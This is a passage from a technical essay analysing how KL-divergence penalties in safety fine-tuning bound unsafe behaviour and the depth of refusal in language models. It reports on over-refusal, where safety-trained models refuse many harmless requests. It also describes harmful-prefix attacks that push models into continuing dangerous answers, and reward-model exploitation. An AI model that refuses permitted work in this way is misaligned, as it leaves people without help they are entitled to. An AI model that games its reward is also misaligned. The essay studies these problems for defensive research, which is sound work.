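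Reversing the penalty also changes the optimum. In the two-response example with a reward of 1 for refusing, the standard objective at $\beta = 0.25$ leads to 93% refusal, while Tang and Munos's formula for the optimum under the reversed penalty gives 81%. At $\beta = 0.05$, the standard optimum complies about once in 120 million times, and the reversed one about 4% of the time. A developer could mistakenly attribute the remaining harmful behaviour to KL penalties in general when a detail of the code caused it.

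In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared such choices by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gave the correct gradient and stable training. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss gave a penalty whose gradient averages to zero, so it added noise without holding the model near its reference, and some runs became unstable. Two papers that report the same $\beta$ may therefore have constrained their models quite differently.

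Other methods put the reference model first in the divergence by design. When Qi and colleagues mixed harmless instructions into their recovery training, they used answers from the original chat model as targets. Raising the probability of answers sampled from a model is equivalent, up to a constant, to lowering the KL divergence with that model as the first argument. This discourages the new model from giving low probability to answers the original would have written for those prompts.

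### Divergences from different references do not add up

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence across two training steps can be larger than the sum of the divergences for each step. Suppose a pretrained model shows some behaviour once in a billion responses, supervised fine-tuning raises this to 1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 10%. The fine-tuned model is 0.15 nats from the pretrained one, and the final model is 0.14 nats from the fine-tuned one. But the final model is 1.75 nats from the pretrained one, about six times the sum of the two steps. So a small divergence from a supervised fine-tuned reference doesn't usefully limit the divergence from the pretrained model.

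Cohen and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a trusted policy never takes some action, while the reference and the trained model both take it with the same tiny probability. The trained model then has zero divergence from the reference, and the trusted policy is very close to the reference too, but the trained model is infinitely far from the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues worry that a base model only imitates the people whose text it learned from. In the teaching experiment, a cap of 10 nats lets the model do something the reference would do about once in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. If they are right, the model stayed within 10 nats of the base model but was more than 10 nats from the human behaviour the base model was supposed to represent.

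### What a small average divergence guarantees

Once the contexts, direction and reference are fixed, a small divergence does guarantee something. Pinsker's inequality says that if two distributions differ by $D$ nats, the probability of any event differs between them by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, apply it to the unsafe rate, the share of responses that a judge labels unsafe. Let $h$ be the judge's label, between 0 and 1, let $D_x$ be the divergence on prompt $x$, and let $k$ be its average over a distribution of prompts. Then

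$$\Big| \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h] \Big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sqrt{D_x/2}\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{k/2}$$

The first step applies Pinsker's inequality to each prompt. The second uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

If the KL divergence $k$ is 0.02 nats, the unsafe rate can change by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. For a reference model with an unsafe rate of 15%, the bound allows the trained model's rate to be anywhere from 5% to 25%. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the unsafe rate.

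The bound limits improvement as much as harm. Lowering the unsafe rate by $\Delta$ requires an average divergence of at least $2\Delta^2$ nats on the prompts measured. Llama-2-7B produced harmful output on 68.6% of Qi and colleagues' instructions, so any model that brought this rate to zero would have to diverge from it by at least 0.94 nats on average over those instructions. The exact minimum is somewhat higher. Some movement on harmful prompts is therefore unavoidable if the reference is unsafe there. This calculation applies to responses to plain requests and doesn't involve token depth.

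A small average over all prompts is also compatible with a large divergence on a rare subset of them. Suppose harmful requests make up 1% of the prompts and the overall average is 0.02 nats. If all of the divergence falls on the harmful requests, their average is 2 nats, the value at which the bound no longer rules out even a complete change in behavior. The same overall average is therefore compatible with a complete loss of safety on harmful requests or a complete repair.

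The distribution on which KL divergence is measured can easily differ from the one that matters, as it did in a study by Latif and colleagues. They tried to restore safety to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and one of their methods was GRPO with a KL penalty that tied the model to its starting point. During training, every prompt included an instruction to assess the request and refuse if it was harmful, and the software computed the penalty with that instruction present. They removed the instruction for testing because people who download an open model can't be relied on to include it. As they point out in an appendix, bounding the divergence in plain chat, without the instruction, would require measuring it there, which the training penalty doesn't do. The small values in their logs therefore don't limit how much the tested unsafe rate could have changed.

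The unsafe rate barely changed, from 15.44% before GRPO to 15.25% after, over 1,600 responses to 200 harmful prompts. The interval for the difference was roughly −1.9 to +1.6 points. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 93% to 88%, partly because the trained model more often failed to give a final answer. The small change in safety is consistent with a small divergence in plain chat, but the penalty didn't guarantee that safety would change so little.

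Even on the training distribution, the small logged values don't prove that the model hardly moved, because they are per-token averages and the total per response is much larger. The average stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, and responses averaged roughly 750 to 790 tokens. That allows up to about 1.5 nats per response, for which Pinsker's bound is 87 percentage points. The conversion is rough because the software drew tokens from a sharpened and truncated version of the model's probabilities but computed the divergence from the unmodified ones.

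For small changes to the weights, Latif and colleagues also describe what KL divergence can't detect. If training shifts the weights by a vector $u$, the average divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, u^{\top} F u$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, records how sensitive the model's outputs are to each direction of change in the weights. $F$ is an average over the training prompts, here with the safety instruction attached. In directions to which those outputs are insensitive, the weights can move a long way at almost no cost, and the effects may appear on other prompts or only inside the network. One alternative they tested pulls the weights themselves back towards their starting values, equally in all directions. This doesn't depend on any set of prompts, although it does depend on how the network happens to encode its function in weights. Their best method combined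 this pull with evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights and keep moving towards those that score well. It reduced the unsafe rate to 9.94%, against 13.75% without the pull. The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the training algorithms differed as well.

A divergence measured on one distribution can still be empirically informative about another. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets of its earlier abilities. In a small image-classification experiment, results from supervised and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve of forgetting against divergence. This is a reason to expect less collateral damage from a low-divergence update. However, the finding is an empirical pattern in forgetting and doesn't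 bound unsafe behaviour after a harmful opening.

### Average divergence and worst-case ratios

A different kind of constraint limits how much likelier any single output may become. Suppose no response is more than $c$ times as likely under the trained model as under the reference. Let $H(y) \ge 0$ be the harm that response $y$ does. Then

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, H(y) \;\le\; c \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, H(y)$$

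Expected harm can rise at most $c$-fold, however severe the worst responses are and whether or not anyone has identified them.

This idea comes from Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted distribution by a score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of taking the best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that picking from the top 10% makes expected cost at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and the top 1% at most 100 times. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the reason, which is that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

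Average KL allows much larger relative increases in rare events. If the reference model gives a catastrophic response once in a million times, a trained model with $c = 10$ can give it at most ten times in a million. With a divergence of 0.02 nats, the trained model could give that response about once in 350 times, nearly 3,000 times as often as the reference. This is still far below the increase of 10 percentage points that Pinsker's bound allows, but it is alarming for a catastrophic response.

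The difference is greatest when harm has no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed quantities, whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. It proves that a model can raise the average of such a quantity without limit while its divergence from the reference shrinks towards zero, by putting a little extra probability on ever more extreme outcomes. If the tails are light, a small divergence keeps the average close to the reference's. The paper is concerned with errors in reward models, and the open reward models it tested looked light-tailed, so this failure is possible but not shown to occur in current training. An unsafe rate can't rise without limit, since each response counts at most once.

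Rényi divergences are a family of measures that includes KL divergence, at order 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, at infinite order. Higher orders give more weight to outputs that have become much more likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares KL and Rényi penalties under attacks designed to inflate a reward model's score. With a KL penalty, the score kept rising with divergence while a better measure of quality rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the score and the quality measure tended to rise together and level off.

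A ratio of at most $c$ implies a divergence of at most $\ln c$, which is 2.3 nats for $c = 10$, but a ratio bound is not simply a stricter KL limit. Suppose a reference model is safe 20% of the time. A model that removes all the harmful responses and makes every safe one five times as likely is 1.61 nats from that reference and stays within the bound of 10. Another model can break the bound at a distance of only 0.02 nats. The ratio bound also places no limit on how far the probability of harm may fall, whereas Pinsker's bound limits change in both directions.

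Ratio bounds have drawbacks too. Per-token ratios multiply over a long response, so if each token may become 1% likelier, a 750-token response may become more than 1,700 times likelier. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) addresses the corresponding problem with KL in a method that prevents copying by keeping a model close to one trained only on openly licensed text. The method uses the chain rule to divide a KL budget for the whole response among its tokens, and carries unused budget forward to later ones. The paper shows that its guarantee also works with infinite-order Rényi divergence, which bounds the ratio for the worst output instead of an average.

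A ratio bound also protects people only if the reference model is already fairly safe. If the reference is Llama-2-7B, which has a harmful rate of 68.6%, even $c = 1.5$ would permit a model that was harmful every time.

As with KL, whether the bound allows deep refusal depends on where it applies. Suppose again that the reference model begins a harmful answer 80% of the time and turns back in 1% of those cases, and let $c = 10$. If the harmful opening counts as part of the prompt, the trained model can turn back in at most 10% of such cases, which rules out deep refusal. If the bound covers whole responses to the original request, the trained model can turn back in 95% of them, provided it begins a harmful answer in no more than about 8% of its responses.

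## The argument that deep refusal costs little divergence

The argument has three premises:

1. Harmful contexts are rare.
2. Deep refusal changes a model's behaviour only in those contexts.
3. Aggregate KL weights the divergence in each context by how often that context occurs.

If harmful contexts are rare and separable from the rest, even a drastic change in the model's behavior in them adds little to its average divergence from the pretrained distribution. The weighting in this average follows from the chain rule, so the argument depends on whether those two conditions hold and on how much the model has to change in harmful contexts.

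### The closest always-safe model

The lemma in *ThinkSafe*, by Lee and colleagues, gives the smallest change that makes a model always safe on one prompt. Suppose a filter passes or rejects every possible response to a prompt $x$. Let $S$ be the set of responses that pass, and let $\alpha$ be the acceptance probability, which is the total probability that the reference model gives to $S$. Discarding all other responses and rescaling the rest gives a new distribution:

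$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\alpha} \quad \text{for } y \in S$$

Now take any distribution $r$ that only produces responses in $S$. Within $S$, the reference probability equals $\alpha$ times $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y \in S} r(y \mid x) \ln \frac{r(y \mid x)}{\alpha\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}(y \mid x)} = -\ln \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+})$$

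The first term is the same for every $r$. The second is zero when $r$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}$ and positive otherwise. So the closest always-safe distribution is the reference model conditioned on passing the filter, and its divergence from the reference is $-\ln \alpha$. If the reward is 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails, the RLHF optimum also tends to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}$ as $\beta$ shrinks, and its divergence rises towards $-\ln \alpha$ but never exceeds it.

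The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output on 68.6% of Qi and colleagues' instructions, so its probability of giving a safe output was 31.4%. Making it always safe on such prompts requires a divergence of $-\ln 0.314$, or 1.16 nats per prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the model stays the same on all the others, the average divergence is about 0.001 nats per prompt.

This calculation assumes that every harmful prompt is equally likely to draw a harmful answer, which gives the lowest possible figure. If the model were instead safe 60% of the time on half the harmful prompts and 2.8% of the time on the other half, the overall rate would still be 31.4%, but the average divergence on harmful prompts would rise to 2.04 nats, because the hard prompts would require 3.58 nats each. Averaged over all prompts, the divergence would still be 0.002 nats.

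Harmless prompts may add more to aggregate KL than harmful ones. Lee and colleagues ran Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, on responses to harmless prompts. It rejected 0.63% of those from Qwen3-4B and 11.01% of those from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Conditioning on that filter would add at least 0.006 nats per harmless prompt for the first model and 0.117 for the second. Both figures are well above the 0.001 nats that the harmful prompts add to the average in the Llama example. The effect on quality is small when acceptance is high, since Lee and colleagues show that conditioning shifts the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most $1-\alpha$, the fraction of responses rejected.

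The lemma describes an ideal distribution, and a trained network only approximates it. Lee and colleagues show that if the ideal distribution has a divergence of $\delta$ from the trained model, the trained model fails the filter at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ of the time. For $\delta = 0.05$ nats, the bound is 4.9%. The bound doesn't guarantee that training will achieve a small $\delta$.

### The cost of turning back

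So far the calculation concerns plain requests. For token depth, suppose that after some harmful prefix the reference model recovers, meaning that it turns back to a refusal, 0.1% of the time. Training raises this to 99%. The divergence at that point is

$$0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.001} + 0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.999} \approx 6.8 \text{ nats}$$

That is about six times the divergence needed to make Llama safe on a plain harmful request. But if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the trained model begins a harmful answer to 1% of those, it reaches the prefix only once in 100,000 responses. The change then adds about 0.00007 nats to the average divergence.

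Training the model to recover at later positions too adds very little divergence. Suppose the model has another chance to turn back every few tokens, and training raises the probability that it does so from 0.1% to 99% at each chance. The model reaches the second chance only in the 1% of cases where it missed the first, and the third in only 1% of those. Each time the model reaches the first chance, the total divergence over any number of chances is at most 6.85 nats, compared with 6.78 nats for a single chance.

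Conditioning can also produce deep refusal without extra divergence. Suppose the filter is applied to whole responses and passes those that start harmfully but recover before giving anything dangerous. Conditioning removes every response that fails to recover, so the conditioned distribution always recovers from any harmful prefix it can reach, and its total divergence is still $-\ln \alpha$. If the base Llama recovered 0.1% of the time after a harmful opening, recovery would account for only about 0.015 of the 1.16 nats.

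If a stricter filter rejected every response with a harmful opening, a model could match the conditioned distribution exactly and still have no token depth, because prefixes it never reaches don't contribute to the divergence. The lemma therefore shows that deep refusal can require little divergence, though a model with low divergence may still lack depth.

### Measured divergence on harmful and ordinary prompts

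*SAVeR²* reports the pattern that the argument predicts. It trains reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the full R1 with 671 billion. Training began with a brief supervised stage on 100 examples, followed by GRPO on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests, and problems in mathematics, coding and other fields. GPT-4o graded the safety of both the reasoning and the answers.

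To measure depth, *SAVeR²* averages the next-token divergence between the aligned and base models at each position in a response. The divergence stayed high throughout the response on safety data and very low on general data. Similarly, the share of 313 harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter model resisted rose from 52.1% to 99.0%, while its average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%.

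The comparison of divergences is qualitative, so it supports the general argument more than the specific sizes in the worked examples. The separation was also partly deliberate, because at each step the algorithm removed any part of the safety update that conflicted with the reasoning update. Omitting this correction lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 93.1% to 90.6%, so most of the model's ability seems to have survived without it. The base model had already been trained for reasoning, so these measurements don't give the distance from a purely pretrained model.

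*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives further evidence that the change on harmful prompts is large. It compares several training methods by their divergence from the base model on malicious queries. Supervised methods with augmented data were more robust than DPO (direct preference optimization), and they diverged more and more evenly across token positions. The paper concludes that a model must deviate further from the unaligned one to be more robust. However, comparing a few methods can't establish that this is necessary, and the comparison covers only malicious queries.

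The results for *ShallowDefend*, in which a model assesses the user's intent and writes down a decision before replying, are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues compared three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B: the ordinary model, the same model with a system prompt asking for the assessment and decision, and a safety-trained model with that prompt. For each held-out attack conversation, they had the ordinary model write the final reply, then measured how far the versions' next-token distributions diverged along that text.

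When both were given the prompt, the trained and untrained models diverged across the assessment phase. The divergence peaked near the decision and then faded. Both models differed sharply from the ordinary, unprompted model from the first token onward. Since the untrained model also differed from it, the prompt must account for this gap.

The prompt requires an assessment before every reply, even to harmless requests, which complicates the premise that safety training changes the model's replies only in harmful contexts. The method changes nearly everything the model writes relative to the ordinary model in plain chat, but the effect of training may be much smaller relative to a reference model with the same prompt. Ma and colleagues ran the comparison only on attack conversations, so their results don't show how much training changed responses to harmless requests.

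The measurement was also made on the ordinary model's replies, which contain no assessment or decision. Its "assessment phase" is a range of positions where the trained model would normally write its assessment, so the curves are rather indirect evidence of how training changed the assessments.

To test depth separately, Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be a refusal, then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a handful of tokens. Llama became considerably more resistant with training, though its resistance weakened as the supplied text grew longer. Training made Qwen3 only slightly more resistant. Putting the change in a short span early in the response made refusal somewhat deeper, but not reliably.

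### Rarity in training

Harmful requests are common in safety training, even if they are rare in ordinary use. Ma and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless conversations in equal proportion. On such a mixture, making the base Llama always safe would require an average divergence of 0.58 nats, about 500 times the average when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. If a developer capped the average divergence in training at 0.1 nats, the model could not become always safe.

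Unlike a cap, an ordinary KL penalty has the same optimum whatever the mixture of prompts, because the objective averages the reward and the penalty over the same prompts. If harmful prompts become 1,000 times rarer, the penalty for changing the responses to them shrinks by a factor of 1,000, and so does the reward. The same holds for harmful prefixes. Rarity keeps aggregate KL low, but it doesn't help the reward outweigh the penalty, so this part of the argument is weaker than it first appears.

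The penalty's effect depends on the size of the reward relative to $\beta$. Suppose recovery from a harmful prefix earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the reference model recovers 0.1% of the time. The optimal policy then recovers 99% of the time if $\beta$ is about 0.087, and more often if $\beta$ is smaller. Ma and colleagues used 0.001, as did *SAVeR²* for all but its largest model, where it used 0.01. At these values, the penalty would hardly affect the optimal policy, although it could still affect how training gets there.

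Rarity makes deep refusal hard to learn. If the model reaches a prefix once in 100,000 responses and then recovers once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning would have to sample about 100 million responses to produce one recovery. A behaviour can therefore add almost nothing to the divergence and still never appear in training. If developers supply the harmful prefixes themselves, as Qi and colleagues did, each prefix contributes the full 6.8 nats, but at $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty is only 0.0068, compared with a reward of 1.

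### Safe responses that are not refusals

The 1.16-nat figure for Llama depends on counting a response as safe if a judge didn't label it harmful. A base model can pass that test by rambling or by missing the point of the question. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Falcon3-7B-Base does not refuse, yet its unsafe rate is 73%, so 27% of its output is judged safe. Much of its output is degenerate text that doesn't really answer the request. Conditioning this model on passing the judge would produce a divergence of 1.31 nats, and the resulting model would always be judged safe but still wouldn't refuse.

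The divergence that refusal requires depends on how often the reference model explicitly refuses. *SafeEvo* (2026) measures refusal separately from compliance and finds that models with only pretraining refuse between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, and that both refused 3% of harmless ones. The poster adds in a comment that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense.

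A model that refuses 48% of the time must diverge by 0.73 nats to refuse every time. The divergence is 1.90 nats for a model that refuses 15% of the time and 2.04 nats for one that refuses 13% of the time. It therefore stays modest for most of these models even if they must refuse explicitly, rather than just give responses that pass a judge. Falcon is the exception, because the divergence grows without limit as the refusal rate approaches zero.

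These figures apply when the model can refuse in any way the reference model might. Training it to use one fixed sentence increases the divergence, as the second term in the lemma shows. If that sentence has ten tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.3, always beginning with it produces a divergence of 12 nats. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, which jump from a harmful answer to a refusal mid-sentence, probably increase divergence in a similar way. A developer who wants deep refusal with the least divergence would do better to use recoveries that the reference model is more likely to produce.

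### When the reference almost never recovers

A base model might recover from a long harmful prefix far less often than once in 1,000 times. The divergence needed would then be larger, but it grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. The table shows the divergence needed to reach 99% recovery from different starting rates. The largest $\beta$ is the strongest penalty at which the optimum still reaches 99% recovery, with a reward of 1 for recovering.

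| Recovery rate in the reference | Divergence at the prefix, in nats | Largest $\beta$ | Attempts per recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.5 | 0.109 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.8 | 0.087 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13.6 | 0.054 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 20.5 | 0.039 | 1 billion |

Lowering the recovery rate from one in 1,000 to one in a billion triples the divergence and roughly halves the largest permissible $\beta$, but it multiplies the number of attempts needed to find one recovery by a million. A low recovery rate is therefore much more of an obstacle to finding good examples than to satisfying the penalty.

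Lee and colleagues had this problem with plain harmful requests, where sampling directly from the model can yield few acceptable refusals. They told the model in an added instruction that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then trained it on the resulting responses without the instruction. When they sampled with the instruction, the filter rejected only 4.84% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses to harmful prompts and 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's.

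The instruction also changes which safe responses the model gives, so the training target is no longer the closest one. Lee and colleagues show that the average extra divergence is at most the average of $\ln(1+V)$, where $V$ measures how unevenly the instruction raises the probabilities of different safe responses. If it multiplies them all by the same factor, $V$ is zero and there is no extra divergence. If $V$ is 1, the extra divergence is at most 0.69 nats. Since $V$ could be large, the instruction doesn't always keep the divergence low.

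The method also needs a model that can already recognize harm and refuse. Lee and colleagues caution that this may not hold for base models without safety training, but some evidence suggests it often does. Pythia 12B refused every harmful request when its prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, although *Base LLMs refuse too* calls many of these "incompetent refusals". *SafeEvo* extracted a subnetwork with under 1% of the parameters from each base model, and these subnetworks refused every harmful query in a set unlike the data used to find them. A network that refused everything would also get a perfect score on that test, so it is weaker evidence of an ability to recognize harm. Both results concern plain requests. Recovering from a long harmful prefix could be much rarer, so the lower rows of the table deserve serious consideration when the reference is a pretrained model.

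### Requests that are hard to classify

Many requests are dual-use. A question about how a pesticide attacks the nervous system might come from a student, a farmer or a poisoner. If such requests count as harmful contexts, then harmful contexts aren't so rare, and a model can't easily change its behaviour on them without also changing it on harmless requests.

A larger number of ambiguous requests doesn't by itself undermine the argument, because the reference model's answers to them are often acceptable already. If 5% of prompts are dual-use and a filter passes 90% of the reference model's responses to them, removing the other 10% adds 0.105 nats of divergence on each of those prompts, or about 0.005 nats averaged over all prompts. That is several times the divergence in the Llama example but still small.

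Separating harmful requests from harmless ones is a bigger difficulty. *SAVeR²* measured refusals on three benchmarks of harmless requests. The starting model refused 4.67% on average. Safety training raised this to 47.67% when the training data had no harmless examples that resembled harmful requests. Adding such examples lowered it to 22.33%, while the average safety score fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%.

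Ma and colleagues saw the same problem even though half of their training conversations were harmless. On one test of unnecessary refusal, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 15.6% to 37.9% with the system prompt alone and to 56.8% after training with the self-checking reward. In a separate experiment on Llama, increasing the share of harmless conversations reduced unnecessary refusals only slightly.

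These refusals show that safety training also changed the model's behavior in harmless contexts. In *SAVeR²*, the increase in refusals from 4.67% to 22.33% implies an average divergence of at least 0.19 nats on the harmless prompts tested. If such prompts make up 1% of ordinary use, they add at least 0.0019 nats to the average, more than the 0.001 nats needed to make Llama safe when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. The best defense of the argument is that the total is still tiny and that better training data can reduce it further. Aggregate KL can indeed stay very low, but it would do so even if the model wrongly refused more than a fifth of those requests.

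## The argument that depth must be paid for in divergence

Young argues that each further position at which a model can turn back adds to its divergence from the base model. The argument begins with an explanation of why safety training is shallow. It takes a single prompt, scores the harm of every complete response from 0 to 1, and looks for the model that minimizes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

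This is the RLHF objective with harm as a negative reward, the base model as the reference, and $\lambda$ equal to $1/\beta$.

### Where harm is decided

Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response given its first $t$ tokens, with the model writing the rest. Each new token can raise or lower $h_t$, but the changes average to zero. Young defines the harm information $I_t$ at position $t$ as the average squared change in $h_t$ when token $t$ appears. The sum of $I_t$ over the whole response equals the variance of the harm score.

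The earlier model refuses a harmful prompt 20% of the time, begins a harmful answer 80% of the time, and abandons 1% of the harmful answers it begins. Its expected harm is 0.792 before the first token, zero after a refusal, and 0.99 after a harmful opening. The harm information is 0.157 at the opening and 0.008 at the later point where the model could abandon the answer, so the opening accounts for about 95% of the total.

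Young then proves that the gradient of expected harm, which tells training how to change the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A position contributes only if the choice of token there affects expected harm. If the first $k$ tokens already determine the harm score, later choices don't change $h_t$, so the covariance is zero and later positions contribute nothing. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. When harm is nearly settled, the gradient is small, because its squared size is at most a constant times $I_t$.

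The exact result holds only for certain judges. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so a horizon at token 5 requires a judge whose score depends only on the first five tokens. Such a judge gives no credit for turning back at token 6. If the judge does give credit for turning back, the signal at later positions is weak but not zero, as in the example.

It also weakens as training succeeds. Once the model begins harmful answers only 1% of the time, the harm information at the later point falls from 0.008 to 0.0001, because the model rarely reaches that point. This is probably the more realistic explanation of shallow safety, and it doesn't require a strict horizon.

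### From harm information to divergence

Young finds that the divergence at each position at the optimum is of order $\lambda^2 I_t$, averaged over prefixes the trained model writes. Positions with little harm information therefore stay close to the base model, which matches the curves Qi and colleagues measured. Young concludes that safety at later positions requires KL divergence proportional to the harm information there, and that greater depth may reduce the model's fluency or knowledge.

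That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the divergence. It can show that a position with little harm information moves little, but not that a position with more must move far. The theorem also assumes a small $\lambda$, which means a strong KL penalty. The value $\beta = 0.001$ used for *ShallowDefend* corresponds to $\lambda = 1{,}000$. At that value, the leading term of the approximation in the example would be about 82,000 nats, while the true optimum is never more than 1.57 nats from the base model.

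The proof also assumes that each position has its own parameters. In an appendix, Young drops this assumption and finds that positions beyond the horizon can diverge too, because updates aimed at the opening also change shared weights. Young calls this divergence incidental and predicts that it won't improve recovery. The late divergence that Bach and colleagues found, much of it in punctuation and formatting, is consistent with this. But the proof shows only that the late changes are uncorrelated with expected harm, which must be true once harm can no longer vary. Training on openings could still happen to make a model better at recovering.

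### The price of recovery

To restore a signal at later positions, Young adds a penalty for failing to recover:

$$\mu\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - \pi_\theta(R \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$Q$ is a distribution of harmful prefixes that an attacker might supply, and $R$ is a set of tokens, such as "Sorry", that begin a return to safety. The weight $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma \le 1$ can weaken it at later positions.

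Beyond the horizon, this objective has an exact solution. Let $p_0$ be the base model's probability of producing a recovery token after some prefix, and let $b = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$. The optimal recovery probability $p^*$ and the divergence at that prefix are

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + b, \qquad D = b\,p^* - \ln\big(1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{b}\big)$$

The penalty raises the log-odds of recovery by $b$. If the base model recovers 0.1% of the time, reaching 99% takes $b = 11.5$ and a divergence of 6.8 nats, the same as in the earlier example. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\mu = 11.5$, the recovery probability falls to about 7% by token 100. Without a discount it stays at 99%, but the divergence is then 6.8 nats at every position, or 678 nats over 100 positions. Young therefore concludes that equally strong recovery at all depths requires unbounded total divergence.

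### Whose prefixes count

The total of 678 nats isn't the divergence in Young's objective. By the chain rule, the KL term in the objective weights the divergence at each prefix by how often the trained model generates that prefix. When Young's proof adds up the divergence needed for recovery, it instead weights prefixes by how often they appear in $Q$, as the recovery penalty does.

A remark in the appendix gives the consistent weighting, which multiplies $b$ at each prefix by $q/\pi_\theta$, the probability of the prefix under $Q$ divided by its probability under the trained model. This ratio is very large for a harmful prefix that attackers often supply and the model hardly ever writes. The optimum therefore recovers more reliably than the formula with plain $b$ predicts. Young's guarantee of a minimum recovery probability still holds wherever a prefix is at least as probable under $Q$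 as under the model.

The correction changes the divergence far more. Suppose the trained model begins a harmful answer to this prompt 1% of the time and then has 100 chances to recover, with training having raised the recovery rate at each from 0.1% to 99%. As in the earlier calculation, the whole series adds at most 6.85 nats each time a harmful answer begins. Because that happens only 1% of the time, recovery adds less than 0.07 nats to the divergence on this prompt, about 10,000 times less than the sum over $Q$. The figure stays bounded however long the response is, so equally strong recovery at all depths doesn't require unbounded divergence. The 0.07 nats is also the figure before any averaging over harmless prompts.

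Greater depth doesn't always need more divergence, even on a single harmful prompt. Two perfectly safe models can be derived from the base model in the example. One always refuses at the first token, and its divergence is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61 nats. The other is the base model conditioned on giving a safe response, which can be either an immediate refusal or a harmful start that turns back. Its divergence is $-\ln 0.208$, or 1.57 nats. The model that has learned to turn back is slightly closer to the base model because it keeps some responses that the other one eliminates.

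A weaker version of Young's claim holds. If two models begin harmful answers equally often and the base model rarely recovers, whichever of the two turns back more reliably has the higher divergence. The KL penalty is also larger if developers supply harmful openings in training and apply the penalty to what follows. Even then, a response that continues one supplied opening adds about 6.9 nats, not 678. Young's result is thus compatible with a small total penalty. It describes how far the model moves on text that an attacker chooses, which is useful to know but isn't what the penalty measures.

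### Why dropping the penalty would not deepen safety

The zero-gradient theorem concerns only expected harm and holds with or without a KL penalty. Beyond a strict horizon, the penalty pulls later positions towards the base model. Removing it would end that pull, but the harm score would still provide no gradient at those positions. If the judge gives some credit for turning back, a weaker penalty moves the theoretical optimum towards recovery, but the signal may be too faint for training to reach it. Young proposes changing the objective instead.

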